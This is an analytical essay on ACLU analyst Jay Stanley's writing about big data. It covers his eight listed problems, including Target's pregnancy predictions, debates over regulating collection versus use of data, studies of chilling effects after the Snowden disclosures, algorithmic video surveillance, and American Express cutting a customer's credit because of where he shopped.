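# Jay Stanley on Big Data: Inference, Scoring, Discrimination and Chilling Effects

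## What Stanley meant by big data, and the eight problems he listed

"Big data" is the practice of searching very large stores of records for patterns that nobody could find by reading them. Retailers use it to guess what customers will buy, lenders to estimate who will repay, and security agencies to look for suspects. The term was fashionable by 2012, and people were arguing about how the practice affects privacy, given that companies already held most of the records.

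Jay Stanley is a senior policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), where, according to his ACLU biography, he edits Free Future, a blog on emerging technology. An older ACLU biography lists him as a former analyst at the technology research firm Forrester. He makes his own arguments in his blog posts, while the ACLU states its formal positions in letters to government.

The ACLU began objecting to the practice soon after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when it was usually called data mining. In 2002 Americans learned that the Pentagon was working on a project called Total Information Awareness. *Even Bigger, Even Weaker* (Stanley and Steinhardt, 2007), which reprints an ACLU report from January 2003, describes the project as a plan to link thousands of databases and search them for suspicious behavior. Congress first barred the project's use against Americans and later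 shut it down. A parallel plan for airline passengers would have used travel records, real estate histories, credit card records and personal associations to pick out suspicious travelers. In the 2003 report, the ACLU doubted that either plan could work, because ordinary lives are full of oddities and coincidences that look like patterns.

In *Eight Problems With "Big Data"*, a post of April 25, Stanley (2012) wrote that big data was probably the hot topic at that year's South by Southwest Interactive conference, where he had spoken on a panel about whether it was a privacy threat or a business model. He thought the term was in many ways just a new buzzword for data mining, but he wanted it used precisely. To him it meant that whoever stores enough information can mine it for correlations the human brain cannot perceive, because they stretch over too long a time or too many data points. He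 distinguished this from the general fact that companies and agencies hold a lot of personal information. He borrowed the 'macroscope' comparison, which likens big data to a telescope or microscope because it makes visible what nobody could see before.

The 2003 report had drawn a related line in a footnote. Data mining, strictly speaking, looks for patterns in an existing collection, and need not involve identifiable people at all; the footnote's example is a store finding that sales of beer and diapers both rise on Friday nights. Data surveillance is the gathering of information about one identifiable person. Most of Stanley's eight problems arise where the two meet, when somebody applies a pattern found in the crowd to an individual. In his order, they are:

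1. Big data gives organizations a reason to collect more data and keep it longer.
2. By combining a person's data with vast outside data sets, the holder can infer new facts about that person.
3. Many people, perhaps most, do not know how much data others collect about them or what they do with it.
4. Big data tilts the field further toward large institutions, which can use what they learn to manipulate individuals and extract the most each will pay.
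5. It may widen the gaps between people, since companies and governments can easily pick out those who are already disadvantaged and treat them worse.
6. Banks and insurers can use it for "risk analysis" that penalizes a person for what other people did, a form of economic guilt by association.
7. Police and security agencies can use it to tag people who then suffer for it without due process or even knowledge, and it is poor at spotting real terrorists.
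8. Over time people will grow reluctant to do anything that puts them under the macroscope, a chilling effect he took up five days later in *The Potential Chilling Effects of Big Data*.

Stanley presented all eight as privacy problems. The first three concern who gathers the data, what it reveals, and who is aware of that. Several of the eight, especially the fourth to the seventh, are at least as much about power and fair treatment, and would remain even if nobody minded what the institutions knew.

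### Problem 1: a reason to keep everything

Data mining turns up correlations that nobody predicted, so nobody can say in advance which records will matter. A company that deletes a record gives up whatever a later analysis might have found in it. Stanley concluded that "you might as well collect it and hold on to it."

Stanley gave no formula, but the reasoning can be written as one. A company will keep a record when *p* × *v* > *c*, where *p* is the chance that some future analysis finds a use for it, *v* is what that use would be worth, and *c* is the cost of keeping it. Suppose storing a customer's purchase history costs one cent. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a use worth more than ten dollars would justify keeping it. Big data raises *p* for every data set. The formula leaves out whatever the customer stands to lose, because *c* covers only what the company pays.

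This also explains why Stanley thought hype was enough to make managers keep data. They have to decide before anyone knows *p*, so they act on what they believe it to be. In the long run, he wrote, the incentive would grow with the proven usefulness of big data, but in the short run the buzz was "enough to do the trick." He was unsure how much of the buzz was deserved. In a follow-up, the ACLU's *Big Data Revolution or Overhyped Fad*, he called some applications "very cool" but "a bit… empty" and said nobody could yet know whether the idea would be transformative.

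The 2003 report predicted that if the government's screening programs failed to find terrorists, officials would feed the computers more personal information in a vain effort to make the concept work. Combined with the 2012 argument, this means that little inside an organization would stop it from accumulating data, since success and failure are both reasons to collect more.

Target, the retailer in Stanley's main example, collected data much as he would expect. It gave each shopper a code, the Guest ID, and linked it to every purchase, coupon, refund, survey, help-line call and website visit it could. "We want to know everything we can," the company's statistician Andrew Pole said in *How Companies Learn Your Secrets* (Duhigg, 2012). Target could also buy data on a shopper's job history, reading habits, political leanings, and any bankruptcy or divorce. It declined to tell Duhigg what data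 it bought.

### Should the law govern collection or use?

If accumulating data is a problem in itself, the obvious remedy is to limit what organizations may collect. The most prominent case against that remedy came from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), which advised the Obama White House. PCAST's *Big Data and Privacy* (2014) accepts, almost word for word, Stanley's premise that nobody can know what information may later be extracted from a collection, since that may depend on other data sets or on algorithms that do not exist yet. But the council argued against limiting collection. Sensitive facts are often only latent in data when it is collected, it reasoned, so a rule at that stage would have to block a great deal of harmless-looking material and lose the benefits of using it.

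The council divided the field into collectors, analyzers and users, and attributed harm to the users, reasoning that a database harms nobody until someone acts on it, for example by refusing insurance. Its first recommendation was therefore that policy should focus more on actual uses of data and less on collection and analysis. It made an exception for clearly private settings, such as a person disclosing health data, but only where consent could be meaningful. Brookings' *Use Restrictions and the Future of Surveillance Law* makes a similar argument about government surveillance, that the law should allow relatively widespread collection but strictly regulate what happens afterward.

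PCAST's working group included Eric Schmidt, Google's executive chairman, and Craig Mundie, a senior adviser at Microsoft who had argued for the same shift in *Foreign Affairs* that spring. Their company ties are relevant, but they do not show that the argument is wrong.

Bedoya and Vladeck (2014), two privacy scholars at Georgetown University, did try to answer it, in comments to the Commerce Department that August. They argued that mass collection takes deliberate steps. A face recognition system cannot identify a passer-by without a database of faceprints, which somebody has to build. When regulators in Ireland and Hamburg objected to Facebook's database, the company had to delete the faceprints of its European users. Similarly, a shop that wants to track phones by their Wi-Fi signals has to buy equipment for the purpose. Bedoya and Vladeck also used the council's own premise, that nobody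 can foresee what data will reveal, to argue that nobody could write a list of forbidden uses in time.

Their best example shows that a promise about how data will be used lasts only as long as the people who made it, or their successors, want to keep it. In 1942 Congress repealed the confidentiality protections of the census, and the Census Bureau gave the War Department block-by-block data on where Japanese Americans lived. The bureau's role came to light only in 2000.

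Other risks do not depend on any decision by the data holder. Brookman and Hans (2013), in *Why Collection Matters*, listed five dangers that begin with collection: breaches, snooping by employees, unwanted secondary uses, government access and chilling effects. They argued that a company fully controls only the unwanted uses, and that a later owner or a bankruptcy can undo its policy even on those. Schneier (2016), in *Helen Nissenbaum on Regulating Data Collection and Use*, summarizes a talk in which Helen Nissenbaum makes a more philosophical version of the argument. She relies on Philip Pettit's idea of domination, the power to interfere in someone else's affairs. On that view, the collector's power over people is a harm even if the collector never uses it.

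Stanley's statements on this question are mostly about government. The National Security Agency was then collecting the phone records of practically every American, and said in its defense that it searched them only when it had a reason. Stanley (2013), in *The NSA, the Constitution, and Collection vs. Use of Information*, endorsed his colleague Alex Abdo's reply that the government violates the Constitution when it seizes a journal without a warrant, even if no official ever reads it. Stanley also called for constitutional protection against mass collection without a warrant in an essay on a Widener University law blog. This argument is strong against a government agency but does not apply to a shop, because the Fourth Amendment restrains only the state.

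For shops, the use-based view is stronger than its critics liked to admit. Bedoya and Vladeck conceded that a ban on medical profiling could have stopped Target from identifying pregnant customers, even though Target would still have held the purchase records. They also called the choice between the two approaches something of a straw man, since the law can do both. But a use rule barely weakens the incentive in problem 1. A retailer that may not profile pregnancies still has good reason to keep the receipts, because they may later serve a purpose that nobody has yet thought of or banned.

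That makes retention the harder question. Brookman and Hans thought deletion was almost certainly the most effective control on data a company already holds. PCAST thought it technically unlikely that anyone could define or enforce limits on retention, because copies are scattered and a company often cannot find everything it has about one person. But PCAST also proposed policing uses by tagging data with its origin, permitted uses and destruction date. If those tags are good enough to audit use, they should be some help in auditing deletion too.

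### Problems 2 and 3: what Target worked out about its customers

Stanley's example of inference was Target's pregnancy model, as Duhigg had reported it two months earlier. In 2002, two marketers asked Pole whether he could tell that a customer was pregnant even if she did not want the company to know. Shopping habits are hard to change except around events like a birth, and because birth records are usually public, other retailers would learn of the baby once it arrived. Target therefore wanted to reach women earlier, in the second trimester.

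Target ran a baby registry, so it knew that certain customers were expecting. Pole could look at what these women bought and find what set their purchases apart. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2014), a digital rights group, mentions unscented wipes and magnesium supplements. Target then applied the pattern to shoppers who had never registered. According to the passage of Duhigg's article in KDnuggets' *How Companies Learn Your Secrets* (2012), Target used about 25 products together to give each shopper a "pregnancy prediction" score and estimate her due date.

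None of the customer's purchases was a secret, since she revealed each one to Target at the till. Target inferred the sensitive fact only by combining her data with other people's. Stanley distinguished three kinds of fact that this kind of analysis can reveal: facts a person would keep from the data holder, such as a pregnancy that her friends know about but a retailer does not; facts she would keep from everyone; and facts she may not know herself, such as early signs of Parkinson's disease or an unconscious attraction to red or purple products.

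Stanley saw them all as matters of control. People like to control "what other people do and do not know about them," he wrote, and he called this the core of privacy. On this account, Target intrudes even if it stole and published nothing, because it now knows something the customer had not chosen to tell it. The account fits the first two kinds of fact well but the third slightly less well, since people can't decide whether to disclose something they have never noticed. In that case, the customer may have lost the chance to be the first to know.

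Individual control over one's own data, the remedy Bedoya and Vladeck favored, is weaker against inference than against collection. The women who signed up for the registry supplied the examples that let Target classify women who had not. An unregistered shopper could refuse every survey and still be predictable from her groceries, because her refusal would not change the pattern. PCAST doubted that regulators could control "mere inference" as long as nobody published or used the result, but it thought people should be able to correct what a company had inferred about them once the company was using it.

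The best-known evidence of how accurate the inferences were is an anecdote in Duhigg's article. As MPR News' *What companies know about your shopping habits* (2012) retells it, a man walked into a Target outside Minneapolis to complain that his teenage daughter had been getting offers for baby products, and she turned out to be pregnant. *Forbes* then ran a headline saying that Target had figured out a teen girl was pregnant before her father did, and the story spread worldwide in that form.

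The story that Target predicted a teenager's pregnancy rests on very little evidence. Piatetsky (2014), in *Did Target Really Predict a Teen's Pregnancy?*, reports the objections of Eric Siegel, whose conference had hosted a talk by Pole in 2010. Siegel pointed out that the father is anonymous and that Duhigg only implied that the model had caused the mailing. The girl might have been put in the wrong marketing segment by accident. Siegel added that Target deliberately scattered baby products among unrelated ones, so a father should have noticed nothing. This last point is weaker than it looks because, in Stanley's summary of Duhigg, Target began hiding the ads after it found that customers were alarmed, and an earlier mailing could have been undisguised. Siegel also had an industry to defend. Still, he is right that nobody has substantiated the link between the model and the mailing, and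 the AI Incident Database's *Target didn't figure out a teen girl was pregnant before her father did* (2020) describes the prediction as "allegedly" correct.

Pole's project is much better documented than the anecdote. He described it on a public stage, on video, and then to Duhigg, until Target told him to stop talking. Stanley's argument depends only on the project, although his remark that Target sometimes knew before a woman's family did depends on the anecdote.

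Kaiser Fung, a statistician Piatetsky quotes, raised a different doubt. He said Target mixed its coupons because it knew that many of the women receiving them were not pregnant. This can happen even with a good model. In an invented example, 200 of 10,000 shoppers are pregnant, and the model flags 80 percent of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. It then flags 160 pregnant women and 490 shoppers who are not pregnant, so about three in four flags are mistakes. For selling diapers, mailing the flagged shoppers is still much better than mailing everyone, but a flag doesn't establish that a particular customer is pregnant. Stanley's phrase for what data mining produces, "new facts", is too generous, because many of its products are guesses that an institution may still act on.

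Fung's explanation is also relevant to problem 3. Stanley took the decoy ads, for things like lawnmowers, as proof that Target was hiding what it knew, and said this "tells you all you need to know" about how aware customers were. If Target mixed its coupons partly because its guesses were unreliable, the decoys are weaker evidence than he claimed. The marketers' original question to Pole is better evidence, because in asking it they assumed the woman might object.

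Stanley offered no survey to support his wider claim that most people do not understand what happens to their data, but even PCAST, which disagreed with him about data collection, agreed with the substance of it. PCAST described an "unhelpful blizzard" of privacy notices, many of which amount to a company saying it can do anything it wants. To take the burden off consumers, it proposed that they choose a privacy profile once and that companies have to conform to it or decline their business.

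### Inference from text, and data the government buys

Large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of text, can make guesses about a person without the registry, tidy purchase codes and department of statisticians that Target needed. Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich measured this in 2023, in *Beyond Memorization*, by giving models the comments of real Reddit users and asking for traits such as location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right about 85 percent of the time, and much stronger models have appeared since. The correct answers came from human readers of the same profiles, so the test shows that a model can cheaply infer what a patient stranger could work out given more time. It did not test whether models can infer Stanley's third kind of fact, which the writer herself does not know.

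Being able to read material with little effort matters most when someone has already gathered it, and US agencies have long bought such material. The 2003 report cited an $8 million Justice Department contract with ChoicePoint, a company that compiled and sold files on individuals. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts the files the government may keep on citizens who are not under investigation, and buying from a company let agencies get around that restriction. Stanley and Steinhardt noted that by 2006 government auditors had found four agencies spending $30 million on contracts with data sellers, 91 percent of it for law enforcement and counterterrorism.

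The ACLU (2014) told the White House in formal comments that the Privacy Act does not cover the government's use of commercial databases. People in those databases had no right to be notified, or to see or correct their records, which were often wrong. The ACLU asked agencies to publish the same privacy assessments for data they bought that they already had to publish for their own.

According to the 2003 report, Americans were protected in practice because their records, each harmless on its own, were scattered across many databases and took effort to combine. A language model that can read, summarize and compare files of any format removes much of that effort. A limit on what Target may do with its receipts does not bind an agency that buys them, unless the law also restricts the agency. PCAST acknowledged this possibility in a single sentence, saying that the law might forbid the government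 some uses that it allows private firms.

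## Watching by machine and chilling effects

An agency that buys or intercepts millions of records will have software read nearly all of them, and several American commentators have argued that this invades nobody's privacy. Heather Mac Donald of the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, made this argument in defending CAPPS II, the plan to screen airline passengers by computer. She wrote that nobody had investigated a passenger unless the system flagged that passenger's entries for a human to follow up: "The computer has no idea what those zeros and ones represent." In 2006 James Jay Carafano of the Heritage Foundation and the technology policy researcher Kim Taipale argued that wiretap law was obsolete because it did not account for automated monitoring, which could find terrorists' connections "without human beings ever looking at anybody's emails."

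In *Computers vs. Humans*, Stanley (2012) quoted and rejected both arguments. The National Security Agency had just refused to tell two senators how many Americans it had eavesdropped on, saying in part that finding out would violate Americans' privacy. Stanley guessed that algorithms had scanned many agency records that no person had read. If so, someone would have to look at those records for the first time to count the Americans, and the agency was relying on the same distinction as Mac Donald.

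The view he opposed has some merit. Spam filters scan every message their users receive, and hardly anyone feels spied on by them. Stanley used one himself and admired how well it worked.

### The argument from consequences

He gave his full answer the next day, July 3, in *Privacy, Computers, and Consequences (Computers vs. Humans Part 2)*. Set out in steps, it runs as follows:

1. People mind being overheard because of what may happen to them as a result.
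2. What an eavesdropper can bring about depends on its connections to other people and institutions, and not on its intelligence.
3. Computers can have such connections.
4. Monitoring by a computer can therefore be as threatening as monitoring by a person.

Stanley used a story from Milan Kundera in which the Czech police destroyed a leader of the Prague Spring by recording his talks with a friend and broadcasting them on the radio. This worked because everyone says things in private that would ruin them in public. Stanley granted that a smarter listener draws better conclusions. A crude program might label someone an anti-globalization activist for saying "globalization really sucks," and miss both the sarcasm and the speaker's seat on the board of an international bank. But a mistake like that makes the program more dangerous if anyone acts on it. Email-monitoring software can also pass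 on what it finds, by alerting an analyst or other computers that will judge the person later with no human involved.

Some of Stanley's cases support his argument better than others. People stuck in an elevator sometimes tell a stranger what they would never tell a friend, since they will not meet again. The stranger is the kind of listener Stanley's argument needs, intelligent but harmless. But the speaker chose to confide in him. If he had secretly read her diary, she would probably object even if she never saw him again. The case explains why people talk freely, but it is weaker evidence on whether an uninvited listener wrongs them.

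A priest belongs to the same community as the person confessing, and only a duty of confidentiality keeps the secret from spreading. This suggests that rules could make a computer safe too, by cutting it off from anyone who might act on the information. It is less clear that such rules would remove all discomfort, since some people squirm in front of a priest they trust completely. Stanley replied that "Embarrassment is nothing more than a form of fear," but if every kind of unease counts as fear of consequences, no example could count against the theory.

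Stanley's strongest example is the dumb but powerful bureaucracy. Most people have met an official with no common sense whose decisions changed their lives, and Stanley thought stupidity and power were the worst combination of all. The example shows that an observer can hurt people without understanding them. The harm may not be an invasion of privacy, though, since a clerk who wrongly refuses a permit misuses power without necessarily prying.

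Stanley's argument is harder to apply to a scan that nobody ever acts on. Suppose a program searches a million people's email for signs of terrorism, finds nothing and deletes its copies. Stanley's partial answer is that nobody knows beforehand whose mail will set off an alarm. If a scan has a chance *q* of wrongly flagging someone, and a flag would do that person harm *h*, everyone scanned bears an expected harm of *q* × *h*. Those who know about the scan also have a reason to watch what they write. But if the scan is secret and nothing can possibly follow from it, his account implies that nobody's privacy has suffered. He and Mac Donald agree more on the principle than they seem to, but she set the flagged cases aside, while he thought the whole system mattered because anyone might be flagged.

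On Stanley's July view, an inference locked in a machine and never used harms no one. That is hard to reconcile with his April account of privacy as control, on which Target's pregnancy guess was an intrusion even if no coupon followed. The two views are closest where Stanley writes about people's need to control the "reverberation" of private conversations. On that reading, control matters because it lets people manage the consequences, so they have no ground for complaint when there can be no consequences.

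Stanley seems to have settled on consequences as the test of a privacy invasion. In *The Dawn of Robot Surveillance*, Stanley (2019) wrote that a privacy invasion is "not some metaphysical concept" and is related to harm. Nissenbaum's argument from domination would be a better repair. Under it, Target's unused inference counts as an invasion because Target could use it tomorrow, but a spam filter that its owner controls does not. The argument also fits Stanley's later objection to the government seizing a journal that no official reads.

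Croll (2012), in *Big data is our generation's civil rights issue*, argued that big data is harmful because people lack control over how it is used. The Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg replied in August 2012, in the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Asking the right questions*, that inferring facts about people is "at most a privacy issue." He argued that it becomes a civil rights issue when a person or institution can act on the inference, because they can then discriminate against people or frighten them out of thinking and speaking freely. He thought most people would not mind a computer knowing their innermost secrets if they believed it would never judge them or act on what it knew.

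This agrees with Stanley about what people fear, but allows for a privacy wrong that has no consequences. Sandberg also saw a difficulty with regulating only the acts, because an institution can use an inference silently and nobody notices an offer they do not get. Silent uses are also a problem for Stanley's eighth worry, since watching can chill people only if they know or suspect it is happening.

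### From one Facebook score to a nervous society

Stanley had set out that worry on April 30, two months before the posts on computers and humans. Facebook counted users' clicks to rate how interested they were in each friend, and a developer had written a small program that displayed the scores. After hearing about it, Stanley felt "kind of self-conscious" whenever he clicked on a friend's update. He wrote that he had no particular reason beyond knowing that Facebook was watching him in that way. This evidence is one man's passing feeling, and it does not fit well with his July argument, because he did not expect anything to happen to him.

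He then imagined the same thing everywhere, with companies tracking people's half-conscious habits across their whole lives, comparing them with those of millions of others and judging people in unpredictable ways. People might then become "quivering, neurotic beings living in a psychologically oppressive world." Their anxiety would come mostly from the unpredictability. A shopper who cannot tell which purchases will count against her has some reason to worry about all of them, whereas a driver who knows the speed limit has to watch only her speed.

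Stanley admitted, "I have no idea how likely such a scenario is," but said it was still another reason for good privacy protections. A bad outcome of unknown likelihood can justify precautions, but a legislature cannot judge how much to give up for them without knowing how likely the outcome is.

In July he compared this vision with David Auerbach's essay "The Stupidity of Computers." Auerbach argued that computers cannot handle the ambiguity of ordinary language and work best with fixed categories, such as the relationship status on a Facebook profile. People would therefore sort themselves into such categories and come to see themselves that way. He called the result a "flattening of the self."

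Stanley (2012), in *Will We Mold Ourselves To Match Our Data?*, found Auerbach's argument persuasive, with two qualifications. First, bureaucracies had been sorting people into categories for centuries, and factories had taught whole populations to live by the clock. Second, he expected computers to become more flexible, accurate and quirky, and so to adapt to people more than Auerbach expected. He was right about that, as language models now handle ordinary conversation without fixed categories. The two men were describing different pressures. Auerbach feared that people would conform to the categories they can see, though they can also game them, while Stanley feared that people who cannot see how a system judges them would become cautious in general. Stanley thought the two effects might reinforce each other.

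### What happened when people learned they were watched

The best natural test came in June 2013, when newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The documents revealed PRISM, a program through which the agency obtained data from American internet companies. In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) examined whether people then stopped reading about subjects that might look suspicious. He took 48 English Wikipedia articles matching terrorism keywords that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack," and counted their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014. The articles drew more than 81 million views.

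Average monthly views fell from about 2.78 million before the revelations to 2.25 million after them, a drop of 19 percent. To separate a sudden fall from a trend already under way, Penney fitted the equation

*Y*ₜ = β₀ + β₁ · time + β₂ · after + β₃ · months after + error

where *Y*ₜ is the number of views in month *t*. β₀ is the starting level and β₁ the monthly trend before June 2013. β₂ measures the immediate jump or fall, and β₃ any change in the trend afterward. He ran the same analysis on other articles for comparison.

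| Articles | Fall in June 2013 | Trend afterward |
|---|---|---|
| All 48 on terrorism | Over 30% | No significant change |
| 47 on terrorism, without "Hamas" | Just under 25% | From rising to falling |
| 30 on terrorism that raised most privacy concern | About 26% | From rising to falling |
| Domestic security, without two outliers | About 19%, not significant | No significant change |
| Infrastructure | About 2%, not significant | No significant change |
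| All of English Wikipedia | About 15% | No significant change |

The immediate fall in traffic looks real, since about ten percentage points remain after subtracting the 15 percent dip across Wikipedia. In the table, traffic to the 30 sensitive terrorism articles fell only seven points more than traffic to the domestic security articles. The gap widens, with falls of 25 percent and 7 percent respectively, once Penney corrects for each month's traffic tending to resemble the previous month's. He analyzed the groups separately, and finding a significant fall in one but not the other is weaker evidence of a difference than a direct test would be.

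The lasting effect is more doubtful, because it appears only when the Hamas article is excluded. There was a good reason to exclude it, since two wars in Gaza sent its traffic to many times the usual level. Penney also asked 415 internet users how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). He took this as a sign of chilling, though it is slightly below the midpoint.

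Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker had earlier found a smaller effect in Google searches. Tucker summarized the study in *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance* (Wittes, 2014). They had raters judge whether using each of 282 search terms might get a person into trouble with the government or with a friend, then tracked the terms through 2013 in the United States and its ten largest trading partners. American searches for the government-sensitive terms fell by about 5 percent. People abroad also searched less for personally sensitive terms such as "eating disorder." Tucker had expected no effect, but Marthews, who ran an advocacy group, had expected one.

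Other research found little effect. Sören Preibusch's *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* (2015) used data from Microsoft's Bing search engine and other sources to follow American web users for 30 weeks after Snowden's revelations. Searches for "privacy" rose by at most 0.003 percentage points in the first week, and the birth of Prince George in July 2013 attracted far more searches than PRISM-related topics. Tor, a system that hides what its users do online, gained at most 15,000 American users. Views of Wikipedia's article on surveillance rose by 75 percent but returned to normal by the fifth week.

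Preibusch measured whether people sought out privacy and protective tools, while Penney measured whether they avoided risky subjects. Someone can stop reading about dirty bombs without installing Tor, so the results don't necessarily conflict, although Penney treated his as contradicting studies like Preibusch's. A 2013 laboratory experiment by Yoan Hermstrüwer and Stephan Dickert, which Penney also describes, challenges his findings more directly. It found little sign that the risk of embarrassing exposure online made people behave more conventionally, though its participants may have selected themselves into that risk.

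All the traffic studies concern a government program and a burst of news, so they do not directly test Stanley's fear of constant commercial scoring. They are relevant, though, to his claim that people react to consequences. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) models surveillance, the authorities' tolerance and the severity of punishment as separate variables, and compares the model's predictions with real cases. After the news about PRISM, people knew of more surveillance and read less, even though punishments had not changed. In Hong Kong, where surveillance was already high, a new national security law raised the penalties, and Twitter users deleted old posts and moved away from political subjects. Both surveillance and punishment seem to matter, as Stanley's account would predict.

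Laboratory experiments test his comparison of computers with people more directly. Schlund and Zitek (2024) describe four in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*. In one, 157 students thought up ideas for a theme park over Zoom while either a research assistant or an "AI Technology Feed" appeared to monitor them. The feed was an account the researchers had made. Both groups received a message that they weren't producing enough ideas. The students who believed software was watching criticized the monitoring more and did worse on the next task.

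People can resent a machine's judgment more than a person's, which goes beyond what Stanley claimed. Schlund and Zitek attribute this to people's belief that algorithms misread context, which makes only a narrow range of behavior feel safe. They cite a student who said of automated exam monitoring, "I try to become like a mannequin during tests now." In their largest experiment, 814 people imagined working in a call center, and they objected less to the algorithm when its purpose was to help workers improve. An earlier study by Raveendhran and Fast found that people preferred software to human feedback in such settings. This is good evidence for the consequences account, because the same monitoring bothers people less when it has no consequences for them.

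A camera that only records seems to affect people less than a human observer does. *Who Is in the Room?* (2026), on AI recording in children's emergency care, cites a meta-analysis in which people reported changing their behavior in front of video cameras, but at lower rates than under direct human observation.

None of this shows that surveillance turns people into nervous wrecks. In *Big brother*, Seymour, McNicoll and Koenig-Robert (2024) had 54 students spot faces hidden behind a flickering pattern, and monitored some of them on closed-circuit television. The watched students noticed faces looking straight at them after 2.87 seconds on average, against 3.65 seconds for the others. Plain striped patterns produced no such difference. Being watched changed an automatic part of how the students saw, but their anxiety did not rise and most called the feeling of surveillance mild. This is weak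 evidence against Stanley's scenario, because the study covered one short session with human watchers and excluded people who were generally very anxious. Settling the question would take an experiment with years of pervasive scoring, which nobody has run.

### The Chinese scores that were not what they seemed

*China's Nightmarish Citizen Scores Are a Warning For Americans* (Stanley, 2015) described a Chinese system, run by Alibaba and Tencent, that gave people a score between 350 and 950. According to Stanley, political posts, buying video games and having friends who misbehaved would all lower a person's score, and anybody could look up anybody else's. The government, he wrote, would make the system compulsory by 2020. He saw no chance that the American government would explicitly launch such a program soon, but feared that American institutions would drift toward one. He said that many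 of the ACLU warnings that critics had called "merely theoretical" no longer were.

Three days later he added a correction. Other writers had questioned the accuracy of his source, and he wished he had said more clearly how little he could verify because of the language barrier and the shortage of reporting by journalists who knew China. He still thought the scoring systems sounded "plenty bad."

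China did not introduce a compulsory universal score in 2020. The score between 350 and 950 came from Sesame Credit, a commercial product of an Alibaba affiliate. The government's own social credit system has relied mostly on company records and blacklists, such as those of people who ignore court judgments, rather than on a single score for every citizen. Blacklists can do serious harm, but the post is not proof that the future Stanley feared already existed.

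### Cameras that judge

Cameras suit Stanley's argument better than databases do, because people can see them. *The Dawn of Robot Surveillance*, his 2019 report for the ACLU, is about video analytics, software that interprets footage as it comes in. A shop camera in the 1980s recorded to a tape that nobody watched unless something happened. Watching live was little better. Justice Department experts had found that most people's attention fell below acceptable levels after 20 minutes at a monitor. Stanley acknowledged that the public had become used to cameras, and his account of consequences explains why, since almost nothing cameras recorded ever had consequences for anyone. Software that can monitor every feed and alert a guard connects being recorded with facing consequences.

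Stanley expected the chilling effect to be strongest with anomaly detection, in which a program learns what is normal in a place and flags departures from it. In his example, two old friends are being silly in the street until one remembers that the cameras overhead may report them as "anomalous." They stop, though probably nothing would have happened to them. People would learn to ask themselves what counts as normal and stay within it. Stanley compared the feeling to driving with a police car behind you. The comparison fits the first few weeks of monitoring well, but it may not fit years later if people get used to being watched.

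The report repeats Stanley's "quivering, neurotic" passage from 2012 almost word for word, but applies it to cameras and omits his admission that he had no idea how likely it was. Little of the evidence available by then justified the extra confidence. The evidence does support a milder claim, that some people avoid lawful behavior when they think it might count against them.

Stanley did not assume that the technology would work. Vendors claimed success rates above 90 percent, but when cameras watch thousands of people, even an error rate of one or two percent can make a system useless. At 2 percent, a system in a mall with 10,000 visitors a day would wrongly flag 200 of them. Such errors would give every visitor a reason to be nervous, because the system could flag anyone at random. Stanley wanted policymakers to prohibit video analytics for mass surveillance and restrict its other uses.

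By March 2025 the software had changed. In *Machine Surveillance is Being Super-Charged by Large AI Models*, Stanley (2025) explained that older systems could detect only objects that engineers had laboriously trained them to recognize. Vision language models, which combine image recognition with what a language model has learned from text, might find a zebra without ever having seen a picture of one, by knowing that it looks like a striped horse. Analyzing video with Google's Gemini model appeared to cost about ten cents an hour, or $2.40 a day for a camera running continuously, so the expense of watching that had protected people in 2019 was disappearing.

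Users can also instruct the new systems in ordinary language. Stanley's examples include asking for an alert if a Black man enters the neighborhood or "if someone is behaving suspiciously." The second request doesn't define suspicious behavior, so a passer-by has no rule to follow even if she wants to. This is the unpredictable judgment Stanley imagined in 2012, and the models were still unreliable. When the research firm IPVM tested one security product, it found some results very impressive and others very bad. By that July, Stanley was writing on the ACLU site about Flock, a surveillance company using AI to report drivers to the police based on their patterns of movement.

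## Scoring people by what others like them do

Stanley feared being watched mostly because of what institutions would do with the results. In each of problems 4 to 7 on his 2012 list, an organization compares a person with many others, puts her in a group, and treats her according to how it expects that group to behave. A shop may charge her more, a company may give her worse service, a bank may cut her credit, and the police may start watching her.

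Stanley worried that a store that knows how badly he wants something and how much he can afford "can extract the maximum profit from me." Suppose a blender costs a store $20, and two shoppers would pay up to $50 and $40 for it. If the store has to set one price, it earns the most by charging $40, and the first shopper pays $10 less than her limit. If it knows both limits, it can charge each shopper her maximum and take that $10. Personal prices can also help people, though Stanley did not discuss this. If the second shopper could pay only $30, the store's best single price would be $50 and she would go without, but a personal price of $30 would let her buy the blender.

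In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, published early findings on what it calls surveillance pricing. Its staff found that sellers can use details such as a shopper's location and browsing history to set individual prices. Their examples used hypothetical shoppers, so the findings are better evidence that the tools exist than of how often stores use them to overcharge people.

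Stanley also expected sorting people to widen the gaps between them. His favorite example is a man whose bank judged him by other people who shopped where he did. The case shows how one institution's guess about a person can put him at a disadvantage with the next.

### The man who shopped in the wrong places

The man was Kevin Johnson, 29, who ran a public relations firm in Atlanta. He told ABC News that he had never made a late payment, and his credit score was 764 out of 850 (Cuomo, Shaylor and colleagues, *'GMA' Gets Answers*, 2009). In October 2008 he came home from his honeymoon to find a letter from American Express cutting his limit from $10,800 to $3,800. One reason it gave was that other customers of places where he had recently shopped "have a poor repayment history with American Express." According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, he had used the card at Amazon, Walmart, Starbucks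 and similar places. The company would not tell customers whether particular stores counted against them.

American Express told UPI (2009) that it was trying to balance its customers' needs with "prudently managing credit risk." Two days after the broadcast, it dropped shopping patterns from its model. It said the practice was "confusing to card members" and had never been the sole reason for a cut, according to a second *'GMA' Gets Answers* story (Cuomo and Shaylor, 2009). American Express, the company in the documented case, had stopped three years before Stanley wrote in 2012 that card companies "sometimes" did this.

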